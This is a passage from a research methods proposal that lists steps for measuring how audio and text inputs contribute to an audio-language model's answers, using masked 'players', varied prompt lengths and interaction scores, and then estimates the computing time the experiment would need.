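2. *List the status of each part.* State what is masked and counted, what is masked but not counted, and what is held fixed. A sensible default is to fix the template and instructions, treat any in-context example as one player and make each word of the question and options a player.
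3. *Fix the audio pieces.* Use the same windows for every model and prompt, such as 20 windows of half a second for a ten-second clip. Repeat a subset with 10 and 40 windows, and another with a different filler.
4. *Score the same output.* Use only the letter or word that identifies the chosen option.
5. *Vary the prompt length.* Ask each question with no filler text, with 50 neutral words and with 150. Make the added words players too, and plot each model's share against length.
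6. *Show the sampling error.* Estimate some of the shares twice with different random orders, and once with several times as many orders. Report the audio and text sums as well as the shares.
7. *Add a two-player score.* Calculate it at each length with the same replacements throughout, and report the signed audio, text and interaction terms, as Hasić and colleagues do before converting them to percentages.

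As in the experiment proposed earlier, if adding neutral filler changes only the token-level share, the change is probably a counting effect. If the two-player score changes too, repeating the test with a different filler text would help to show why.

The main experiment needs a manageable amount of computing time. A question and its options might have 35 words, which together with 20 audio windows makes 55 players. The three prompt lengths then have 55, 105 and 205 players, so ten random orders take about 3,650 runs per question, or 730,000 for 200 questions. The two-player scores add only 2,400 runs. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues needed about 23 seconds for 1,500 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor. At that speed, the main experiment would take a little over three hours per model. Audio clips and longer prompts would probably take longer, because they used very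 small images and short questions.
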